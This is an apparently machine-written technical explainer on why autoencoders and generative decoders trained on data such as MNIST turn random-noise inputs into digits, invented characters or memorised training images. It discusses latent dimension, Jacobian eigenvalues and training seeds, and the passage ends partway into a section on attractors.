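# What autoencoders and generative decoders output when given noise

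## How autoencoders and generative decoders work, and what counts as a noise input

An autoencoder is a pair of neural networks trained together to reproduce an input. The encoder turns the input, such as an image, into a short list of numbers, and the decoder turns that list back into an image. An autoencoder trained only on handwritten digits will often output a digit when given television static, a picture in which every pixel has a random brightness. The static contains no digit, so the digit must come from the network. Agarwala, Dees and Lowman (2022) got this result in *Geometric instability of out of distribution data across autoencoder architecture*, using small networks whose encoders produced very short lists.

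This matters in practice because a deployed network will eventually receive inputs unlike its training data, and Agarwala and colleagues point out that it can fail on them silently. A network that outputs a clean digit when given static is a clear example.

### Squeezing 784 pixels into a few numbers

The usual training set for these experiments is MNIST, a collection of 70,000 grey-scale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. Each image can be written as a list of 784 brightness values between 0 and 1, so it is a point in a 784-dimensional space. The encoder that Agarwala and colleagues used passes this list through layers of 128, 64 and 32 units and outputs d numbers, where d can be as low as 2. These numbers are the code, or latent vector, and d is the latent dimension. The decoder has the same layers in reverse order and outputs 784 numbers.

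Both networks start with random weights. For a training image x, the encoder E computes the code E(x), the decoder D computes an image D(E(x)), and the training program measures the distance between that image and x, called the reconstruction error. The average error over the training images is the reconstruction loss. *An Introduction to Autoencoders* (Michelucci, 2022) gives the most common version as the mean of the squared distances, (1/M) Σ ‖xᵢ − D(E(xᵢ))‖² over M images. The program then adjusts every weight in both networks slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times.

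If the code were as long as the input, the encoder and decoder could reach zero loss by copying every pixel, without learning anything about digits. The bottleneck, a code shorter than the input, prevents this. Michelucci trained MNIST autoencoders with codes of 64, 16 and 8 numbers. With 64 the copies were good, and with 16 they were imperfect but almost always legible. With 8, a 4 came back as a 9, and a 2 came back as something close to a 3. That code held too little information to tell these digits apart, and the decoder produced a different digit rather than a grey blur.

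The encoder accepts any 784 numbers, but the loss is computed only on training images, so no term in the loss measures how the encoder handles a photograph of a shoe. Michelucci tried one on a digit autoencoder with 64-number codes, and the network could not reproduce it. The reconstruction error was 0.062, compared with 0.022 for the worst of 10,000 test digits. Both the shoe and static are out of distribution, meaning that they are unlike anything drawn from the source of the training data.

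### Decoders that receive noise in training

A decoder can be used without its encoder, because it returns an image even when given a code that did not come from one. Several kinds of generative model make new images this way. They differ in the noise they receive during training.

In a variational autoencoder, which Kingma and Welling introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013), the encoder gives a mean and a spread for each number in the code. Training adds Gaussian noise of that spread to the mean, and the decoder learns to rebuild the image from the noisy code. A second term in the loss pulls the codes towards a standard Gaussian distribution (mean 0, variance 1), so that a user can later draw a code from that distribution and decode it.

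A generative adversarial network has no encoder. In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) trained a generator on fresh random codes from a fixed distribution at every step, and trained a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish the generator's images from real ones. The generator is in effect a decoder, and Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, note that its architecture hardly differs from a variational autoencoder's decoder and that the main difference is how the two are trained.

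A diffusion model trains on real images with Gaussian noise added at many strengths. In the version that *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020) made standard, the network learns to predict the noise in each noisy image. At the highest strength, almost nothing of the original image remains, so generation can start from pure noise.

### Three inputs that go by the name of noise

People say that they "fed noise" to a network when they mean quite different things.

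A noise input may mean random pixels given to an encoder, like the television static in the opening example. *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues, 2024) describes a thought experiment that shows how different such an input is from ordinary pictures. Every pixel is chosen at random, repeatedly, until a person accepts the result as a natural image. For all practical purposes, the person would wait forever. Matching the overall brightness of a digit image does not help, because a digit depends on where the bright pixels are.

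"Noise" may also mean a random code drawn from the distribution on which the decoder was trained. The generator in an adversarial network receives only such codes as input during training. A decoder that produces a face from one is working as intended, so the result does not show how it behaves on unfamiliar input.

They may instead mean a kind of code that the decoder never received in training. If the training codes came from a standard Gaussian, a single number falls outside the range from −5 to 5 about once in 1.7 million draws, so a code full of eights is new to the decoder in every coordinate. With a plain autoencoder, it is even easier to choose such a code by accident, because no distribution of codes is fixed beforehand and the encoder determines where the codes of the training images land. In *Navigating the Latent Space Dynamics of Neural Models*, Fumero, Moschella and colleagues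 (2025) drew two-number codes for MNIST autoencoders evenly from the square between −8 and 8, and part of that square lay outside the region that the encoder used.

Whether an input is out of distribution depends on what the particular network received in training, not on how random the input looks. An image of Gaussian noise is out of distribution for an autoencoder trained on digits but is an ordinary input to a diffusion model. Similarly, a code drawn from a standard Gaussian is ordinary for a variational autoencoder but may be out of distribution for a plain one.

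Some cases are harder to classify. Michelucci also describes a denoising autoencoder, which learns to recover clean digits from digits with random values added to their pixels. This network is trained on noise, but only noise added to digits, so static with no digit in it is still a new kind of input. When an autoencoder is given random pixels, the encoder turns them into a code before passing it to the decoder, and that code may or may not resemble the codes of real digits. Agarwala and colleagues found indirect evidence that it often does not, even when the output looks like a digit.

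### Why noise need not come out as noise

Much of the explanation is that a picture of static takes 784 unrelated numbers to specify, one for each pixel, while a decoder with d = 2 takes only two numbers as input. As those two numbers vary over all their possible values, the outputs trace out a sheet, curved and perhaps creased, inside the 784-dimensional space of possible images. The set of everything a decoder can output is its range. Whatever the encoder received, the final image lies in the decoder's range.

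Arjovsky and Bottou proved that if a decoder takes d input numbers and alternates affine maps (multiply by a matrix, add a constant) with the standard nonlinear functions, its range fits inside a countable union of manifolds, or smooth surfaces, of dimension at most d. Continuous functions in general can exceed this limit. A Peano curve, for example, takes one input number and fills an entire square. When d is smaller than the number of pixels, the decoder's range has measure zero, meaning that it takes up no volume in the space of images, so a picture of random static lands on it with probability zero. The range can also have fewer than d dimensions, as *Latent Geometry and Memorization in Generative Models* (2017) observes, because some inputs may not affect the output.

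The linear case shows how much of the static survives. Michelucci notes that an autoencoder with a linear encoder, a linear decoder, squared-error loss and suitably normalised inputs is equivalent to principal component analysis, which finds the d directions in which the data vary most. The network's possible outputs form a flat sheet through the middle of the data, and the network replaces every input with the nearest point on that sheet. If the input is static whose pixels vary independently and by equal amounts, a sheet of 8 dimensions keeps, on average, 8/784 of that variation, or about 1 percent. This remainder appears in the output as a mixture of the eight patterns in which handwritten digits differ most. A nonlinear network bends the sheet, so the 1 percent figure no longer holds exactly, but the input must still pass through eight numbers.

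A trained decoder's output should look like a digit because training moves the decoder's output surface towards the training images. The reconstruction loss can only fall if D(E(x)) gets closer to x for those images, so every successful training step pulls the surface towards them. A decoder with random, untrained weights also has a range of at most d dimensions, but its outputs look like nothing in particular, so the number of dimensions alone does not explain the resemblance. Adversarial training has a similar result through a different method; *Universality Theorems for Generative Models* (2019) describes the generator's goal as reproducing the data manifold as closely as possible.

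The data manifold is a thin, curved region of input space that researchers think the training data lie in or near. A few quantities, such as slant, stroke width and loop size, are thought to account for most of the differences between handwritten 3s, so the 3s occupy far fewer dimensions than the 784 pixels in each image. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues review the evidence, including several studies whose estimates of the dimension of common image datasets are all orders of magnitude below the pixel count. They also treat the exact manifold as a modelling choice, since real data may lie near a surface rather than on it, and the dimension may vary across the data.

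So the decoder can only output points on a thin surface, and training has made that surface pass through the digits. When the input is static, the closest output the decoder can produce may well be a digit, but the argument doesn't guarantee it. In *Digits that are not* (2016), random images were put through a trained MNIST autoencoder, and the first reconstructions still looked noisy. The argument also weakens as d grows, and it does not apply to a diffusion model that works directly on pixels, because its starting noise contains as many numbers as the finished image.

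### What the argument leaves open

The encoder determines where on the surface the output lies, using weights that training adjusted only for digits. Because it reduces 784 numbers to only d, a huge number of inputs map to each code, and most of them are meaningless as pictures. The code it assigns to a given noise image is a by-product of fitting the digits.

The whole surface need not resemble the data, because the loss constrains it near the training images but only weakly between or beyond them. Agarwala and colleagues argue that when the latent dimension exceeds the dimension of the data manifold, the network uses the spare dimensions to fit the data slightly better. The resulting surface is too large and can include shapes that are not digits.

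Even codes drawn from the distribution a generator was trained on can produce images unlike real data. In *Learning Disconnected Manifolds*, Tanielian, Issenhuth and colleagues (2020) start from the fact that a neural network is continuous and Gaussian codes form one connected region, so the outputs must form one too. Real digits probably do not, because no gradual series of genuine digits leads from a 0 to a 1. Suppose the gap between these two classes of image has width D, and the output never moves more than L times as far as the code does. Then a straight line from a code that gives a 0 to a code that gives a 1 must include a length of at least D/L where the codes give images in neither class. A Gaussian distribution gives those codes some probability, and from this the paper derives an upper limit on the share of a generator's outputs that can look like real data. The limit falls as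 the gap widens or the number of classes rises.

The theorem assumes cleanly separated classes of equal weight and a generator that covers them, and Tanielian and colleagues expect their bound for many classes to be loose. The theorem does not predict how many bad samples a given MNIST generator will produce, but it does show that a decoder can return bad images even when its codes come from the right distribution.

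### Training seed and sampling seed

People use the word "seed" for two different random choices that affect what a network outputs when given noise. A seed is a number that fixes the output of a random number generator, so that a program makes the same "random" choices each time it runs.

The training seed fixes the network's random starting weights and the order of the training data. For a variational autoencoder, it also determines the noise added to the codes, since Kingma and Welling's training procedure draws new noise for every batch of images. A different training seed therefore produces a different encoder and decoder, and so a different surface. Both surfaces pass close to the digits because both networks were trained to fit them, but training does not force the surfaces to match away from the digits.

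The sampling seed is used only after training, to fix the noise that a finished generator receives. For an adversarial network or a variational autoencoder, this noise is the random code. For a diffusion model, it is the initial static and any noise added during sampling. With a fixed decoder, a new sampling seed picks another point on the same surface. The "random seed" in *Digits that are not* is the random image from which generation begins, so it is of this kind. A plain autoencoder given one fixed picture of static has no sampling seed. Its weights determine the entire output, and with the same data and architecture, only a different training seed would have given it other weights.

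## MNIST autoencoders shown random pixels

Two autoencoders can reconstruct digits equally well and still produce different images from the same noise. Agarwala and colleagues looked for such differences by training one small network at many latent dimensions, with two training seeds, and giving every trained copy the same kinds of noise image. Networks with very few latent dimensions returned digits, which varied from one noise image to the next. Networks with more latent dimensions returned much the same shape for all the noise images. The shape looked like a pen stroke but was not a digit, and it changed with the training seed.

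### The networks and the noise sets

Each encoder has layers of 784, 128, 64, 32 and d units, and the decoder mirrors them, giving each network about 220,000 adjustable parameters. Most layers apply a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The encoder's last layer has no ReLU, so codes can contain negative numbers. The decoder's last layer applies tanh, which keeps each pixel value between -1 and 1. Each network trained for 300 epochs, or complete passes through the 60,000 standard MNIST training images. One set of networks used training seed 0 and another used seed 1.

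Agarwala and colleagues used no regularisation (penalties that keep the weights small or the map smooth) because the geometry of an unregularised network is easiest to interpret. Their results may therefore not apply to regularised networks such as contractive autoencoders, whose loss penalises large derivatives in the encoder.

The paper's text gives d as 2 to 19, which is eighteen values, but it reports nineteen networks, and its tables of output pictures run to d = 20. *Eigenvalues of Autoencoders in Training and at Initialization* (Dees, Agarwala and Lowman, 2022) describes nineteen networks with the same layers and with d from 2 to 20, so the "19" is almost certainly a mistake. With two seeds for each value of d, there are 38 trained networks.

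The team made ten sets of 70,000 noise images each. Within a set, each pixel's brightness is an independent draw from the same distribution, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

| Distribution of each pixel | Mean brightness | Typical distance from an all-black picture |
|---|---|---|
| Beta (0.8, 5), mostly dark | 0.14 | 5 |
| Bernoulli, white with probability 0.13 | 0.13 | 10 |
| Bernoulli, white with probability 0.25 | 0.25 | 14 |
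| Normal, cut off at 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 16 |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 16 |
| Beta (0.5, 0.5), mostly near black or near white | 0.5 | 17 |
| Bernoulli, white with probability 0.5 | 0.5 | 20 |
| Bernoulli, white with probability 0.75 | 0.75 | 24 |
| Beta (5, 0.8), mostly bright | 0.86 | 24 |
| Bernoulli, white with probability 0.87 | 0.87 | 26 |

A Bernoulli pixel is either black or white, and the other distributions allow every shade. (The paper gives the number of Bernoulli sets as four but lists five.) Each distance in the last column follows from the distribution and equals the square root of (784 × the average squared brightness). The team chose the two darkest sets to imitate MNIST's mean brightness of 0.13.

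The pixel scale in the noise experiment is uncertain. The noise paper gives the range as 0 to 1 and describes the final tanh as bringing outputs into that range, but tanh returns values between −1 and 1. Dees and colleagues scaled their pixels from −1 to 1, which fits the tanh. Agarwala, Dees and colleagues (2021) did the same in *Geometry and Generalization*, an earlier study of the same architecture on digits alone. The noise experiment may have used that scale too. The scale affects one explanation of the seed dependence, discussed at the end of this section.

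### Digits from short codes, new characters from longer ones

At the lowest latent dimensions, every output looked like an MNIST digit, but the digit varied between images in the same noise set, between noise sets, and between the two seeds. As the latent dimension d grew, each network came to return the same digit-like image for all the noise sets.

With still longer codes, the outputs stopped being digits. By d = 12, the seed 0 networks produced the same output for all the noise, which Agarwala and colleagues call a generalized character, a shape that resembles pen strokes but is not one of the ten digits. The seed 1 networks also produced a shared generalized character at high d, different from the one for seed 0, though the paper does not give the exact d at which the change occurred. Within each seed, the character also varied with the latent dimension.

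"The same character" is a loose description, because the paper also sorts the outputs at large d into two visual groups, one for noise with mean brightness below 0.5 and one for the rest. The noise's brightness evidently had some effect on the output. The paper includes pictures for three of the ten sets: the Bernoulli set at 0.13, the truncated normal set and the brighter Beta set.

The researchers judged all of this by eye. They did not run a digit classifier on the outputs, count how many of the 70,000 images in a set came back as each digit, or measure how far apart the outputs were. The shift from digits to generalized characters appears in both seeds, so it is more secure than any conclusion about how the latent dimension, d, affects which character appears. Changing d changes the size of two weight matrices, so the same seed gives many of the starting weights different random values.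 Separating the effect of d from the effect of those starting weights would take several seeds at each d, and the experiment had only two.

Still, two seeds are enough to show that the data and the architecture do not fix the character. By contrast, Agarwala and colleagues trained 57 architectures from ten seeds each in their 2021 study and published figures for just one seed, because the others gave similar results. Training on digits made those networks alike near the digits but did not do the same for static.

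*Digits that are not* describes an earlier experiment that produced generalized characters on purpose. The aim was to invent symbols that could be digits in an imaginary culture, and the method was to feed a digit autoencoder's outputs back into it repeatedly. The network used small filters and a sparsity penalty, which lets only a few units be active for any one image. Because there were few filters, each had to be useful for many digits, so the network learned small edges and pieces of stroke, which can combine into symbols of no known type.

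Agarwala and colleagues' network has no filters or sparsity penalty, but its decoder also builds pictures from parts. Each of the 128 units before the last layer adds a fixed pattern of 784 values to a common background, and tanh then limits each total to between -1 and 1. Certain combinations of these patterns form digits. If the code for static produces any other combination, the output will contain parts of digits without being one. This follows from the architecture, although nobody has checked which patterns make up the published characters.

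### Why the output depends on the latent dimension

Agarwala and colleagues explain the three stages by degrees of freedom, the number of independent ways a code can vary. They suggest that with a code of two or three numbers, the network has learned too few features to treat all noise alike, so it assigns noise images to digits haphazardly. With more numbers, it can treat noise images as similar to one another, but its decoder can still produce only digits. Once the code is long enough, the decoder can produce something outside the training set, and it does so for noise images.

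They offer this as a conjecture. The last step has the best evidence, because the eigenvalue measurements described below indicate that the network does use its spare dimensions. The first two steps have no comparable measurement.

A simpler mechanism could account for part of the pattern. A unit in the first layer multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. If the pixels are independent, with mean m and standard deviation s, the unit's sum has mean m Σwᵢ and standard deviation s √(Σwᵢ²) across a noise set. If all 784 weights were equal, the sum's standard deviation for uniform noise would be only about 2 percent of its mean. The sum would then be almost the same for all 70,000 pictures, and for a flat grey picture of the same brightness. If the weights have random signs, they largely cancel in the mean, and the standard deviation is more than half as large as the mean. Real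 trained weights probably lie between these cases.

So a whole noise set may affect the network much like a single grey picture with slight random variation. Agarwala and colleagues describe the sets similarly, as points scattered around a single flat picture. With a long code, the variation may be too weak to change the output visibly. With d = 2, the codes for all ten digits lie in one plane, so even a small change in the code could turn one digit into another. Michelucci's autoencoder with eight-number codes, which returned a 9 for a 4, shows that short codes crowd the digits together. A direct test would be to feed each network a flat grey picture and see whether the same character comes out, but the paper does not report one.

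### How the networks respond to small changes in the input

The output pictures show where each network sends the noise. To study how it gets there, Agarwala and colleagues used the Jacobian, the matrix that says how a small change in each input number changes each output number. For an encoder E, a decoder D and a picture x with code z = E(x), the chain rule gives the Jacobian of the whole autoencoder as

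J(x) = D′(z) E′(x),

where E′ and D′ are the Jacobians of the two halves. J(x) has 784 rows and 784 columns.

Its eigenvalues summarise what happens to small changes. If a change v in the input produces a change λv in the output, λ is an eigenvalue. A value of 1 means the change passes through intact, 0 means it vanishes, and a negative value means it comes out reversed. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs and describe a rotation as well as a stretch, and the angle of the complex number is the angle of rotation. Because every change must pass through d numbers, at most d eigenvalues are nonzero.

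A perfect projection onto the data manifold would have eigenvalues of 1 for changes along the manifold, such as slanting a digit slightly more, and 0 for changes off it. On real digits, the trained networks come fairly close. The mean eigenvalue is near 1 and declines slowly as d grows. The arithmetic and geometric means are similar, so few eigenvalues are extremely large or small. In the 2021 study, Agarwala and colleagues found a median angle below 0.06 radians, or about 3 degrees.

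The networks differ from a projection in one respect. Once d exceeds the dimension of the data manifold, the extra eigenvalues should be zero, but hardly any are, which is the evidence that the networks use their spare dimensions. Even for images of the digit 1, which had the most small eigenvalues, at most two of the twenty were below 0.1 at d = 20.

Training produces these values. Dees and colleagues measured the eigenvalues of the map that decodes a code and encodes the result. These are close to the eigenvalues of the full autoencoder when it copies its inputs well. Before training, none was larger than about 0.005, and at high d their angles were spread almost evenly. The median size was at least 0.5 at every latent dimension after 10 epochs and near 1 after 50. The angles took longer to settle, and at high d more than 5 percent of the eigenvalues were still negative after 10 epochs.

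The pattern is much less regular for noise. The sizes of the eigenvalues vary more for every noise set than for the digits, and their mean changes erratically from one latent dimension to the next, falling below the mean for digits at large d. The angles can take any value for the bright sets and vary less for dark noise, but still more than for digits.

#### Brightness and distance

At large enough d, the mean eigenvalues for the noise sets form three groups. They are highest for the three darkest sets, lower for the four sets with mean brightness 0.5, and lowest for the three brightest. Agarwala and colleagues conclude that the networks learned information about mean brightness.

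The data don't establish that conclusion, because the distances in the table above divide the ten sets into the same groups. The dark sets lie 5 to 14 units from an all-black picture, the middle sets 16 to 20, and the bright sets 24 to 26. Distance alone can change eigenvalues, as the paper illustrates with a sphere. Projecting a point onto a sphere shrinks small sideways movements if the point is far outside and enlarges them if it is near the centre. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effects of brightness and distance. It also lacks a comparison with untrained networks on the same noise. Which ReLU units are active depends on brightness even when the weights are random, so an untrained network might show groups as well.

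#### Orientation

The sign of the product of the d largest eigenvalues gives a clearer result. A negative product means the map reverses orientation, as a mirror turns a left hand into a right one. In the 2021 study, about 6 percent of digits gave a negative product at low d, and fewer than 1 percent did at higher d. At high d, about half of the noise images gave a negative product in all but the darkest sets.

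This is evidence against the idea that the network moves static to the nearest point on its surface of digits. Agarwala and colleagues state in Theorem I.3 that if a map carries a distant point straight onto the data manifold without turning it, the product must be positive and the angles must be zero. The same is true of a map that sends every picture to the nearest point on a smooth surface, because its Jacobian, wherever it exists, has no negative or complex eigenvalues. A network that reverses orientation at a picture of static is therefore not acting as a nearest-point projection there, even if its output looks like a digit or a character.

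One would also expect a share near one half if training had never matched the encoder to the decoder on such inputs. The product of the nonzero eigenvalues equals the determinant of the d × d matrix E′(x)D′(z). Near a digit, training makes the encoder approximately undo the decoder, so this matrix is close to the identity and its determinant is positive. For static, E′(x) depends on which encoder units the static activates, and training never adjusted those units to fit the decoder at that code. If the two matrices are unrelated, the determinant of their product is as likely to be negative as positive. This explanation is inferred from the formula, but it is consistent with the wide spread of angles on bright noise, which resembles the spread that Dees and colleagues found in untrained networks.

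#### Eigenvalues as a warning sign

The practical aim of the 2021 study was to use eigenvalues to warn a user when a network was about to fail, without access to the training data. On digits, the eigenvalues were correlated with the reconstruction error. At d = 20, an increase of one standard deviation in the logarithm of the eigenvalues' product went with an increase of about half a standard deviation in the error.

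The noise results suggest that this rule breaks down far from the digits. At high d, noise has lower mean eigenvalues than digits, so the rule would predict a smaller error, but the actual error is large. The product of the eigenvalues is also negative for about half of the noise images, so it has no real logarithm. The spread of the eigenvalues or the sign of their product might be a better warning. A user could also check the reconstruction error itself, although that has its own problems as a warning.

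### Do the codes of noise lie far from the codes of digits?

When a network outputs a digit for random pixels, the encoder may have given the noise a code like those of real digits, or a very different code that the decoder also turns into a digit. The second explanation is plausible because tanh flattens large values, so a code far from all the training codes could push every pixel close to fully black or white and still leave a recognisable shape.

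Agarwala and colleagues argue for the second possibility at low latent dimensions. They use a smaller Jacobian that belongs to the code. Starting from a code z, decode it to a picture y = D(z) and encode that picture again. The Jacobian of this round trip is

K(z) = E′(y) D′(z),

with d rows and d columns. (The paper writes it with a J and a subscript.) Their Theorem I.1 says that if the autoencoder reproduces x exactly, then K(z) has the same eigenvalues as the nonzero ones of J(x). The reason is that y then equals x, so the two Jacobians are products of the same two matrices in opposite orders. For noise, y is very different from x, and the two sets of eigenvalues come apart.

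K is useful because it depends only on the code, so two inputs with the same code must have the same K, however different they look. For many of the noise sets, the mean eigenvalue of K was not close to the mean for digits, even at low d where the outputs looked like digits. The authors concluded that the codes of noise must on average be far from those of digits.

The inference from different eigenvalues to distant codes relies on their Theorem I.2, which has two parts. In the first, for codes z and z′, the squared distance between the two lists of eigenvalues is at most the squared Frobenius distance between K(z) and K(z′), which is the sum of the squared differences between the matrices' entries. In the second, this Frobenius distance is small when the codes are close. Together, the two parts would mean that a large gap in eigenvalues requires a large gap between codes.

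The first part is false in general. Consider the matrices

A = [[0, 1], [0, 0]] and B = [[0, 1], [0.01, 0]].

A and B differ by 0.01 in one entry, so their squared Frobenius distance is 0.0001. Both eigenvalues of A are 0, and those of B are 0.1 and −0.1. The squared distance between the eigenvalues is 0.02, 200 times the supposed limit.

The proof relies on Weyl's majorisation theorem, which compares the eigenvalues of a single matrix with its singular values, another measure of how much the matrix stretches. Applied to B − A, the theorem limits the eigenvalues of that matrix, but the proof requires a limit on the differences between the eigenvalues of B and those of A. In the example, both eigenvalues of B − A are 0, so Weyl's theorem holds while Theorem I.2 fails.

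An inequality of this kind holds for normal matrices, whose eigenvectors are perpendicular to one another, if the eigenvalues are paired suitably. K is not guaranteed to be normal, and the group has not measured how close it is to normal. In the 2021 study, Agarwala and colleagues needed nearly perpendicular eigenvectors for a different theorem and left estimating the angles between them to future work.

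The possible error grows with the size of the matrix. A 20 by 20 matrix with ones just above the diagonal and zeros elsewhere has only zero eigenvalues. Changing its bottom-left entry from 0 to 10⁻²⁰ gives it twenty eigenvalues of size 0.1. This case is extreme, and the argument about digit-like outputs concerns low latent dimensions, where the worst case is milder. But the example with A and B is possible even when d = 2.

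The second part of the theorem has a separate problem. Its proof uses Taylor's theorem, which requires the Jacobian to change smoothly, but a ReLU network's Jacobian can jump. Apart from the final tanh, the network applies a different linear map in each region of its input space, so two codes on opposite sides of a boundary can have clearly different Jacobians however close they are.

If noise images and digits have different mean eigenvalues, their codes must be distributed differently, because K depends only on the code. But the noise codes need not lie far from the digit codes. In the 2021 study, images of the digit 1 had noticeably lower mean eigenvalues than the other nine digits. If an encoder gave every noise image the code of an ordinary 1, the noise would have a different mean eigenvalue from the digits overall, even though every noise code would lie among the codes of real digits.

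The claim that noise codes lie far from digit codes is plausible but unproved. Measuring the distances between codes would settle it. For each noise image, one would find the distance from its code to the nearest code of a training digit, then compare that with the same distance for test digits, which the network also did not train on. The test digits provide a necessary reference because a network can use any scale for its codes, so a distance of 3 means nothing by itself. The measurement requires no Jacobians, only the codes, which are lists of at most twenty numbers, but the paper reports no such distances.

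### Pixels that are black in every training image

The experiment shows that the training seed affects the generalized character, but not how. One possible source of the effect is the pixels near the edge of the frame that are black in every training image. Nobody appears to have tested this in these networks.

Training adjusts each weight according to its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with that weight. For the weight from pixel i to unit j in the first layer, the gradient on one picture is δⱼxᵢ, where xᵢ is the pixel's brightness and δⱼ is the rate at which the loss changes with the unit's total input. If black is 0 and the pixel is black in every picture, the gradient is always 0. Adam, the training method in the 2021 study, doesn't change a weight whose gradient has always been 0, and the networks in the noise experiment had no regularisation to shrink it. After 300 epochs,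 the weight would still have the random value that the seed gave it.

The untrained weights from always-black pixels have no effect on digits, because the network multiplies them by zero. Noise gives those pixels nonzero values, so 128 units receive a contribution that training never corrected. Dees and colleagues report that each weight into a layer with n inputs starts at a random value between −1/√n and 1/√n. With 784 inputs, the limits are ±1/28 and the standard deviation is about 0.021. If there are k always-black pixels and the noise has mean brightness m, their average contribution to a unit is typically about 0.021 m√k in size. This average varies by unit and seed, but it is the same for every picture in the noise set.

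The contribution also varies between pictures, by about 0.021 s√k, where s is the standard deviation of a pixel's brightness. The constant part is therefore m/s times as large as the varying part. That ratio is about 6.5 for the bright Beta set, 1.7 for uniform noise and 0.4 for the dark Bernoulli set. In bright noise, the leftover weights would therefore push all 70,000 pictures in nearly the same direction, and that direction would change with the seed. If the push is strong enough, which depends on the trained weights and on k, the network could give one answer to all the noise, with the answer depending on the seed.

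The argument changes if the pixels were scaled from −1 to 1. An always-black pixel then has the value −1, so its weight to unit j does receive a gradient, −δⱼ. This gradient is the same for every always-black pixel, so Adam would move all their weights to unit j by the same amount. The weights would keep their random differences but also gain the same learned shift. On static, that shift could matter more than the differences.

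Leftover weights cannot be the whole explanation. PyTorch, the software that Dees and colleagues describe, normally draws the starting weights layer by layer as a program builds the network. If the encoder was built first, all networks with the same seed started with identical first-layer weights, whatever their latent dimension d. Under the 0-to-1 scale, the weights from always-black pixels would then still be identical after training, yet the character changed with d. Some of that change must come from the later layers or from the course of training.

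One could test how much these pixels matter by generating static as before, setting every always-black pixel back to black, and running the same trained networks again. If the characters for the two seeds became more alike, the leftover weights caused part of the difference. A second check would be to train with weight decay, a form of regularisation that pulls every weight towards zero. Under the 0-to-1 scale, it would gradually erase the random values that ordinary training leaves untouched.

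## Autoencoders that turn noise into a stored training image

The MNIST autoencoders were trained on 60,000 digits and turned noise into a digit or an invented character. An autoencoder trained on one image, or on a few hundred, can turn noise into a copy of a particular training image. Such a network is overparameterised, meaning it has far more weights than it needs to fit its training set. Infinitely many settings of those weights would reproduce the training images perfectly but give different outputs for noise, so the output depends on which setting training reaches.

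### One image and a linear network

The simplest case is a network with one square matrix of weights, W, which turns an input z into the output Wz. Radhakrishnan, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Memorization in Overparameterized Autoencoders*, work out what such a network learns when its weights start at zero. Suppose it trains on a single image, written as a column of pixel values x, and the loss is ½|x − Wx|². Each step of gradient descent, with a learning rate γ, replaces W by

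W + γ(x − Wx)xᵀ.

At the first step Wx is zero, so the program adds a multiple of xxᵀ. From then on Wx is a multiple of x, and every later step adds another multiple of the same matrix. The changes stop when Wx = x, which gives

W = xxᵀ / |x|².

For a training image with two pixels, x = (3, 4), |x|² is 25 and W has the rows (0.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64). The noise input (1, 0) produces (0.36, 0.48), which is 0.12 times x, a dimmed copy of the training image. Every other input also produces a multiple of x. The input (−1, 0) gives a negative copy, and (4, −3), which is perpendicular to x, gives a blank image.

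With γ = 0.01, the matrix after t steps is 1 − 0.75ᵗ times the final one. The output is therefore already a multiple of x after one step, and stopping early only makes it dimmer. After ten steps, it has 94 percent of its final brightness.

In a larger image x whose pixels are all either black (0) or white (1), the output is x multiplied by the average value of the noise over the white pixels. For static with brightness spread evenly between 0 and 1, that average is about 0.5. With 100 white pixels, it rarely falls outside 0.44 to 0.56, so nearly every picture of static returns the training image at about half brightness. Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance 1 gives a much fainter copy, which is negative half the time.

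This result depends on the weights starting at zero. If they start at another matrix W₀, training corrects the network's response to x but doesn't change its response to anything perpendicular to x. The noise (1, 0) is the sum of (0.36, 0.48), which lies along x, and (0.64, −0.48), which is perpendicular to it. The network copies the first part but multiplies the second by W₀. Small starting weights add a faint blur to the copy, and large ones can hide it under a pattern that changes with the training seed. The untrained weights from always-black pixels, which may cause the seed dependence in the MNIST experiment, would have the same effect.

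### Several images, and one nonlinear layer

With several training images, the same calculation gives a matrix that projects every input onto their span, the set of all weighted sums of the images. If the images are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1), for example, the noise (1, 2, 0) produces the output (1, 1, 1), which is the sum of the two images. A linear network given noise therefore outputs a blend of the training images and has no mechanism for selecting one of them.

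The projection also weakens as the training set grows. Once there are as many linearly independent images as pixels, their span contains every possible picture, W becomes the identity matrix, and the network returns noise unchanged. So the linear account explains a recognisable response to noise only when there are fewer independent images than pixels.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues extend the result to a network that applies a nonlinear function φ to each output number. If φ is the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), the network undoes the sigmoid on the training images, takes a weighted sum of the results, and applies the sigmoid again. With one training image, noise that would have given a half-brightness copy in the linear case now turns a pixel of 0.9 into 0.75 and a pixel of 0.1 into 0.25, so the picture loses contrast instead of brightness. The proof requires weights that start at zero, a learning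 rate that adapts to each example, and pixels that stay on the same side of φ(0) in every training image. Rescaling all the brightness values to below one half can meet the last condition.

### Convolutional networks need depth

The matrix xxᵀ/|x|² makes every output pixel depend on every input pixel, unless x has black pixels. A convolutional layer cannot do this, because each of its output pixels depends only on a small patch of the input. With 3 by 3 pixel patches, information moves at most one pixel per layer in any direction, so it needs s − 1 layers to cross an image s pixels wide.

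Radhakrishnan and colleagues prove that a linear convolutional autoencoder needs a minimum number of layers to memorise arbitrary images, however many filters each layer has. For the 32 by 32 colour photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset, the minimum is 31 layers. They also give a far larger bound for linear networks, s⁴/9 layers for s by s images, or more than 116,000 for CIFAR-10. Practical networks avoid the problem by shrinking the image between layers, so that a small patch soon covers the whole picture.

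A U-Net is a convolutional network that shrinks an image in stages and then enlarges it again. Researchers trained one on a single CIFAR-10 photograph for 2,000 iterations, then gave it standard Gaussian noise, white squares of random sizes and other CIFAR-10 photographs. It output the training photograph every time. In another experiment, a convolutional autoencoder trained on ten photographs, one from each class, turned arbitrary inputs into individual training photographs in a single pass. A linear network would have output a blend of the training photographs, so nonlinear networks must have some way of selecting one.

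### Attractors

Repeatedly feeding the network's output back in as its next input makes selection easier to analyse. In the linear example, (0.36, 0.48) comes out as (0.36, 0.48), so the copy stays dim. Every multiple of x is a fixed point, an input that the network returns unchanged.

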